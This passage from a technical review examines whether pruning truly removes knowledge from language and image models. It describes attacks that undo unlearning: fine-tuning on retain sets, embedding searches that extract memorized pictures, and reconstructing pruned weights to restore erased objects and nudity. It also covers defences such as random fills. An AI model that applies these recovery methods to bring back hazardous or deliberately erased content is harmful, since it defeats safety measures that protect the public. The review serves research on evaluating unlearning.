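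Before the attack, the NPO and neuron-pruned models had almost the same extraction strength and utility. Afterwards, the pruned model had recovered less extraction strength, but its utility had also returned to only 0.520, compared with 0.600 for the NPO model. Extraction strength requires exact wording, which a damaged model may get wrong even when it has the fact. Measuring the pruned model's extraction strength on the retained authors would show how much of the gap comes from such damage.

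On the larger Llama-3.2-3B, neuron pruning did worse. After training on both sets, extraction strength was 0.443 for neuron pruning, 0.281 for NPO, and 0.195 for the more protective version of Forget-Retain Pruning. NPO had also preserved more utility than neuron pruning. So deleting neurons is not reliably harder to reverse than gradient-based unlearning.

Pruning more weights made the model more resistant to fine-tuning but much less useful. With the 10% forget set and the smaller model, deleting 3% of the feed-forward weights gave an extraction strength of 0.100 after training on the retain set, and deleting 10% gave 0.064, compared with 0.059 for the never-trained model. After the attack, the model with 10% deleted had a utility of 0.263, less than half of the never-trained model's 0.593.

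### Hazardous knowledge after pruning

Chen and colleagues also pruned Qwen2.5-14B to remove the cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP, then fine-tuned it on the retain set.

| | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: after the attack | MMLU: unlearned | MMLU: after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| Neuron pruning | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
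| Forget-Retain Pruning | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 | 70.7 |

RMU lowered the cybersecurity score by 10.4 points, and fine-tuning restored 7.3 of them. The pruned models regained none of their cybersecurity loss. With Forget-Retain Pruning, the model recovered about a third of its MMLU loss while its cybersecurity score stayed down. This suggests that fine-tuning repaired general damage but didn't reach the targeted knowledge.

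Still, Chen and colleagues point out that the attack is inherently weak against Forget-Retain Pruning. A weight's gradient has its input, $x_j$, as a factor. The rule prefers to delete weights whose inputs are large on the forget set and small on the retain set, so those weights receive little gradient from retain-set text and can hardly regrow. Hazardous text would make those inputs large again. In their TOFU experiments, training on both sets restored more knowledge than training on the retain set alone. Nobody has reported fine-tuning the pruned Qwen on some of the cybersecurity questions and testing it on independent ones. All the unlearned models also scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the knowledge had never disappeared.

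### Magnitude and Wanda

The arXiv searches described earlier missed one of Chen and colleagues' smaller experiments. The team took a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on TOFU and deleted the 3% of feed-forward weights in each row with the highest Wanda scores on the forget set. In a parallel run, they deleted the 3% with the largest absolute values.

Both models stopped working because the deleted weights were needed for all text. Utility fell to zero, and extraction strength fell to 0.033, below the never-trained model's 0.060. An epoch of training on the retain set left extraction strength at 0.033 and raised utility to no more than 0.013. Judged by the forget-set measure alone, these would be the best results in the study, with complete forgetting and no recovery.

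These runs delete the highest-scoring weights, the reverse of ordinary magnitude and Wanda pruning. Two further literature searches found no relearning test on a language model pruned in the ordinary way, with or without a frozen mask. Such a test may exist, since the searches could easily have missed a table in an appendix.

### Does it matter how far the weights move?

The relearning test on image classifiers suggested that models resist relearning better when their weights have moved further from their original values. In the smaller TOFU model, however, distance was not decisive. Gradient ascent changed the weights by a total distance of 0.9, neuron pruning by 121 and the less protective Forget-Retain Pruning by 112. The pruned models could still be restored, and neuron pruning did not resist relearning better than Chen and colleagues' rule.

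They propose a score based on where the changes fall. It compares the squared change in each weight with that weight's importance to each set:

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D),$$

where $D$ holds the squared changes, $F$ and $R$ hold the forget and retain importances from their pruning rule, and the cosine is high when two sets of numbers have their large values in the same places. Across 30 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of relearning, compared with −0.36 for distance. Leaving out the models made with their own pruning rule gave −0.74 and −0.10.

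The score mostly separates pruned models from models unlearned by training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks the models unlearned by training only roughly. It may therefore reflect some other difference between pruning and training, such as the lasting loss of utility.

Xu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that localized changes often produce superficial forgetting and that lasting removal needs a large change in the model's internal representations. Pruning doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it deletes only a few weights but can still alter the hidden states a great deal. Measuring how far the hidden states drift in the pruned TOFU models would show whether the two accounts conflict.

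A relearning test for ordinary magnitude pruning and Wanda would not be difficult to run on TOFU. The experimenter would train one model on all the authors and another without the forget-set authors, then prune both by the same rule to the same sparsity. Both models would then be fine-tuned on half of the forget-set authors and tested on the other half, once with the deleted weights frozen at zero and once with them free to regrow. The deleted weights restart from zero and the fine-tuning text contains nothing about the held-out authors, so regrowth could only help the model use information that the surviving weights had kept. Even a large gain from regrowth would therefore not show that the deleted weights had stored the answers.

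## Can pruned knowledge be recovered without fine-tuning the model?

Recovery is easier to interpret if the weights stay fixed, because fine-tuning text may supply the forgotten answer. If a pruned model answers correctly again after we change only its input or how we pick words from its output probabilities, the surviving weights must have held the answer, unless the change supplied it.

The mutual-information definition makes this exact. Let $\theta'$ be the pruned weights, $Y$ the answer and $z$ something that an experimenter adds to the input. If the experimenter finds $z$ using only the pruned weights and data that is independent of both the weights and the answer, then

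$$I(\theta', z;\, Y) = I(\theta';\, Y).$$

The addition can bring information out but can't create any.

A learned prompt can rarely show that knowledge survived pruning. It is a short series of trained vectors placed before the question in place of ordinary tokens. The text used to train it may contain the answer, in which case the prompt itself may supply that answer. The prompt may also lead the model to answer in the expected format, which raises the score without recovering any facts.

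Other repairs bring in outside information more directly. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) improves pruned models by adding lost components back to the outputs of their attention heads. It identifies those components by comparing the pruned model with the original, so its success is not evidence that the surviving weights held the information.

### Forgotten or displaced?

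Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *(Dynamic) Prompting Might Be All You Need to Repair Compressed LLMs*, set out two hypotheses about compression. The first is that compression destroys knowledge, which the model must then relearn from data through further training. The second is that compression only displaces knowledge, so the model can no longer retrieve it in the old way, but a prompt can provide another.

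They compressed LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B either by pruning with SparseGPT to 50% sparsity or by rounding the weights to 3 bits. They then compared learned prompts with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to the layers. LoRA can store more new facts than a prompt can. They trained each method on about 41 million tokens of the same general text they had used for calibration, either C4 or Wikipedia articles.

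Hoang and colleagues also proposed dynamic prompting. They train two prompts of different lengths, and for each question the model uses whichever receives more attention from the question's tokens.

The table shows their results for the pruned LLaMA-7B. TriviaQA tests whether the model can recall facts, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage.

| Repair | Trainable numbers | Nine-task average | TriviaQA | LAMBADA |
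|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.23 | 28.88 | 74.54 |
| LoRA, smallest | 4.4 million | 57.49 | 33.28 | 70.95 |
| LoRA, largest | 8.9 million | 57.63 | 32.85 | 70.70 |
| Single prompt, shortest | 0.1 million | 57.50 | 29.66 | 71.24 |
| Single prompt, longest | 0.4 million | 57.49 | 30.86 | 70.99 |
| Dynamic prompts | 0.6 million | 57.53 | 30.35 | 70.35 |

(The paper describes all nine tests as multiple choice. TriviaQA normally requires the model to write its answer, and the pruned OPT's score of 18% would be below chance with four options.)

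The pruning results only weakly support Hoang and colleagues' conclusion that the evidence strongly favours displacement. The best LoRA raised the average by 0.40 points and dynamic prompts raised it by 0.30, while the sampling error on an average over these nine test sets is roughly 0.3 points (less when comparing models on the same questions). The gains are small partly because every repair lowered the LAMBADA score by at least 2.8 points. Without LAMBADA, both LoRA and dynamic prompts raise the average by about 0.9 points.

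On TriviaQA, the most relevant test here, the smallest LoRA gained 4.4 points and dynamic prompts gained 1.5. If most of the lost facts were only displaced and a prompt could reach them, we would expect prompts to do about as well as LoRA. The difference could come from facts that LoRA learned from its training text, or from facts that are still in the weights but that a prompt can't reach.

For the pruned OPT model, the order was reversed. Its TriviaQA score rose from 17.79 to 19.12 with dynamic prompts and to 18.79 with the best LoRA. However, the dynamic-prompt results for this model are identical to those of one single prompt on every task. Either the same prompt was selected every time, or the wrong row was copied into the table.

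We can't calculate precisely how much of the loss these methods repaired, because Hoang and colleagues plot the unpruned model's average but don't list it in their tables. If pruning had lowered the average by three points, for example, the best LoRA would have regained 13% of the loss and dynamic prompts 10%.

The paper's main result comes from quantization. Dynamic prompts raised the 3-bit LLaMA's average score from 57.55 to 58.79 and its TriviaQA score from 33.02 to 36.39, compared with 58.06 and 34.86 for the largest LoRA. This is better evidence that knowledge is displaced, but it applies to rounding weights rather than pruning them. Rounding keeps an approximate value for every weight, so it may well leave more knowledge to recover with a prompt than deleting half the weights does.

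Hoang and colleagues also found that attention patterns in the compressed model differed more from those of the uncompressed model with a learned prompt than with LoRA. They interpret this as a sign that the model reaches old knowledge by a new route. But any added prompt changes the attention pattern, because the model spreads its attention over extra tokens, so we would see this difference whether pruning had removed the knowledge or only hidden it.

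The small size of the prompts is a better argument for displacement, though not a decisive one. The shortest prompt added about 80 correct answers per 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and its 100,000 numbers could in principle store 80 short answers many times over. But the prompt was trained on general text, which did not specifically favor storing those answers, so it more likely helped the model use what it already had.

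Even then, the prompt might have helped for reasons unrelated to pruning. One control is to train the same prompt for the unpruned model. If that model also gained 0.8 points on TriviaQA, the prompt would be improving the format or style of the answers, not undoing the damage from pruning.

### Answers that drop a few places

A later experiment recovered answers without a learned prompt. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and tested it on questions in nine languages. With greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next token, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

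They then took the questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly both in writing and when choosing among four options. The pruned model no longer wrote the correct answer but still chose the right option for 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English. Some of those choices were presumably lucky guesses. But the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936 tokens in the pruned model's predictions for such questions, compared with 17 for questions that the unpruned model had already failed.

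An answer that the model ranks third or fourth by probability never appears under greedy decoding, but it often appears if we sample several answers. Pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, while the share of questions with at least one correct answer among ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The sampling result matters more for deciding whether pruning removed the answer, but the pruned model is still less useful because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the ten is right.

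Showing the model one worked example also narrowed the gap between the unpruned and pruned models, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example was not one of the test questions, so it is unlikely to have supplied the answers, but it may have clarified the format.

Some of the apparent failures may have been correct answers. Asked when explorers discovered the Azores, the unpruned model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the pruned model's answer as wrong, although it agrees with the unpruned model's answer and is only less precise.

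A bigger limitation of the experiment as evidence about stored knowledge is that the prompt included a passage for the model to answer from, so it tested whether a pruned model could find an answer in the text. Jin and colleagues also tested this ability in their open-book test, and found that pruning damages unaided recall sooner. Wen and colleagues show convincingly that a pruned model can give a wrong answer even when it still has the ability to give the right one. Repeating the experiment without the passages would show whether a pruned model can also still store facts that it fails to recall.

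Model size may matter too. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion weights, pruning harmed multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as it harmed written answers, so more of the answers seemed to be gone. This isn't a general rule, because Phi-3-mini, which is also fairly small, behaved like the larger Qwen models. Still, the 8-billion-weight result may not hold for the 1-billion-weight models common in unlearning experiments.

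### Searching for an input that brings a picture back

Image generators sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data almost exactly. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) found that many memorized prompts activate the same part of the model. It reported that after pruning weights there, the model resisted attempts to extract training pictures.

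*Finding DoRI* (2025), by contrast, recovered supposedly removed pictures from models pruned with Wanda or with NeMo, which switches off neurons tied to memorized pictures. It searched for text embeddings, the numerical inputs that the generator normally computes from a prompt, and found some that made the pruned models reproduce the pictures. An older attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, had failed on the same kind of pruning, so resistance to one extraction attack can just mean that the attack was too weak.

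The search uses the memorized picture as its target, which breaks the condition on $z$ above. The embedding could in principle carry much of the picture. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the embedding has 59,136 numbers, while the compressed image that the model generates has only 16,384. A control is therefore to run the same search on pictures that the model never memorized. If it reproduces those just as well, the information is coming from the embedding. If it succeeds only with memorized pictures, the weights must still contain some information about them.

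### What the zeros give away

Pruning sets weights to exactly zero. Trained weights almost never have that value, so anyone with a copy of the model can list the pruned ones. After magnitude pruning, the list shows only which weights were small, but after targeted pruning it shows which ones mattered to the material being unlearned.

In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether those positions help undo the deletion. They used Stable Diffusion models from which ConceptPrune had removed one kind of object at a time. Their attack estimated the deleted weights from the surviving ones, without pictures, training or access to the original values.

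Pruned weights can be estimated from the remaining ones because the weights in a trained matrix are partly redundant. Suppose one row is $(2, 4, -6)$ and another is $(1, 2, ?)$. If the second row is half the first, the missing weight is $-3$. Real matrices follow such patterns only loosely, so the estimated sizes are inaccurate. But over 70% of the estimated signs were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

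Getting the signs right matters more than getting the sizes right. Let $D$ be the set of deleted weights feeding one output, and $c = \sum_{j \in D} W_j x_j$ their original contribution. If we restore every size exactly but get each sign right only with probability $p$, independently of everything else, the expected contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c\,] = (2p - 1)\,c.$$

With $p = 0.5$, the weights add only noise. With $p = 0.7$, they contribute 40% of the original amount in the right direction. The experiments are consistent with this. Restoring the correct sizes with random signs gave even lower accuracy on the erased objects than leaving the weights at zero, while restoring the correct signs with random sizes substantially recovered the objects.

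Across 12 kinds of object, a classifier recognized the erased object in 92.7% of pictures from the original model, 8% after pruning and 54% after the attack. The attack therefore recovered

$$\frac{54 - 8}{92.7 - 8} \approx 54\%$$

of the loss. Results varied a lot, from 26% recognition for French horns to 80% for starfish. Recognition of other objects rose from 80% to 91%, close to the original 93%, so the attack also repaired side effects of the pruning. On the same pruned models, 4-bit rounding raised recognition of the erased objects only to 12%. That is unsurprising, because rounding has no way to recover the old value from a zero.

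Erased artistic styles also came back. The match between pictures and prompts fell from 0.31 to 0.25 after pruning and returned to 0.30 after the attack. Nudity was harder to restore. On a set of 4,703 prompts, a detector flagged 461 pictures before pruning, 74 after pruning and only 118 after the attack. One setting of the attack lowered the count to 50.

Pruning hid much of the erased knowledge rather than removing it. The surviving weights and the positions of the zeros held enough information to rebuild a good part of what the deleted weights had done.

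The attack is more limited as a practical threat. It requires the full set of weights, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on only one erased concept at a time, assuming that the attacker knew which concept it was. The original Stable Diffusion model is public, so an attacker could use that instead. The risk is greater for a developer who releases a pruned model and keeps the original private.

### Filling the gaps with random values

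Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the zeros with small random values that resemble ordinary weights, so that an attacker can't easily tell which weights the developer deleted. If the spread of these values is too narrow, they stand out as a cluster near zero, and if it is too wide, they disrupt the model.

Suppose the developer has filled a share $\alpha$ of the weights. Let $\sigma_M$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the fills and $\sigma_U$ that of the ordinary weights, and assume that both follow bell curves centred on zero. The probability that a weight within $w$ of zero is a fill is

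$$p(w) = \frac{\alpha\, m(w/\sigma_M)}{\alpha\, m(w/\sigma_M) + (1 - \alpha)\, m(w/\sigma_U)},$$

where $m(x)$ is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve lies within $x$ of zero. Say that 1% of the weights are fills and the ordinary weights have a spread of 0.02. If the fills have a spread of 0.001, a weight within 0.001 of zero has about a 15% chance of being a fill. If they have the same spread as the other weights, the chance is 1%, so the weight's size gives nothing away.

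Random fills left recognition of the erased objects at 10% or less. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the defended models, recognition reached only 6% with the smallest fills and 11% with much larger ones, compared with 54% without the defence.

The attack failed completely on the smallest fills, which is suspicious because the formula implies they should be the easiest to detect. Perhaps the attack checked only for exact zeros, in which case the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it. The defence also leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so any information they hold about the erased concept remains.

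### Would it work on a language model?

Zhang and colleagues tested only image generators. The attack could plausibly work on a language model too, because pruning it with a targeted rule leaves the same visible zeros, and its weight matrices may be redundant in a similar way. But facts might be harder to recover than objects. A picture of a church can have many small errors and still be recognizable, whereas a name or date is wrong if one token is wrong, so a partial repair might recover the general subject but not the answer.

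Recovery probably also depends on how much was pruned. ConceptPrune deletes about one weight in a thousand, so almost the whole matrix is left for estimating the missing weights, whereas at 50% sparsity only half is left. Chen and colleagues deleted only 3% of the feed-forward weights in their TOFU experiments, so their pruned models would be good candidates for testing both the attack and the defence.

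### Reading the hidden states

Another approach is to look for the knowledge in the model's hidden states rather than its answers, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read one kind of information from those states. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a probe for factual knowledge. The method pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and records the hidden state at the last token in every layer. A separate linear classifier for each layer learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and the final score comes from the layer whose classifier does best on a development set.

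That score averages over correct answers only, so a probe that rated every answer as correct would do well. For an unlearning test, the difference between the probe's average scores for correct and incorrect answers would be safer. The probe should also be trained on facts that nobody tried to remove and then tested on the forget set, so that it can't learn the forgotten answers from its training labels. A model never trained on the forget set, pruned to the same sparsity, would show how well a probe can do using only the plausibility of the answers.

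*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) applies true-or-false probes to pruned language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. It trains the probes on statements and their negations about all but one of several topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tests them on the remaining one. This is a good precaution, because a probe that succeeds on an unseen topic must be using a general signal of truth in the hidden states. However, the paper aims to preserve truthfulness during compression, not to delete the facts being tested.

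*How Pruning Reshapes Features* tested how well existing sparse autoencoders, trained on the original models, could reconstruct the hidden states of pruned ones. For Gemma 3 1B, the autoencoder left 1.1% of the variation unexplained before pruning, 2.4% after Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity and 7.7% after magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. Yet Wanda pruning had raised perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so the model could hardly predict text.

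Hidden states can therefore look almost intact by this measure even when the model's answers are useless. That doesn't mean the facts survived, because a few very large values can account for most of the variation in a hidden state, and the details that distinguish one birthplace from another could easily be in the unexplained 2.4%.

Probes have a similar weakness, because a linear classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The hidden-state transfer by Kim and colleagues would be a more direct test if the hidden states came from a model pruned to forget some TOFU authors. If the receiving model had never learned about those authors but named the right books and birthplaces, the pruned model's remaining weights must still have been computing the answers. Neither this test nor a probe on deliberately pruned facts seems to have been published for a language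 model.
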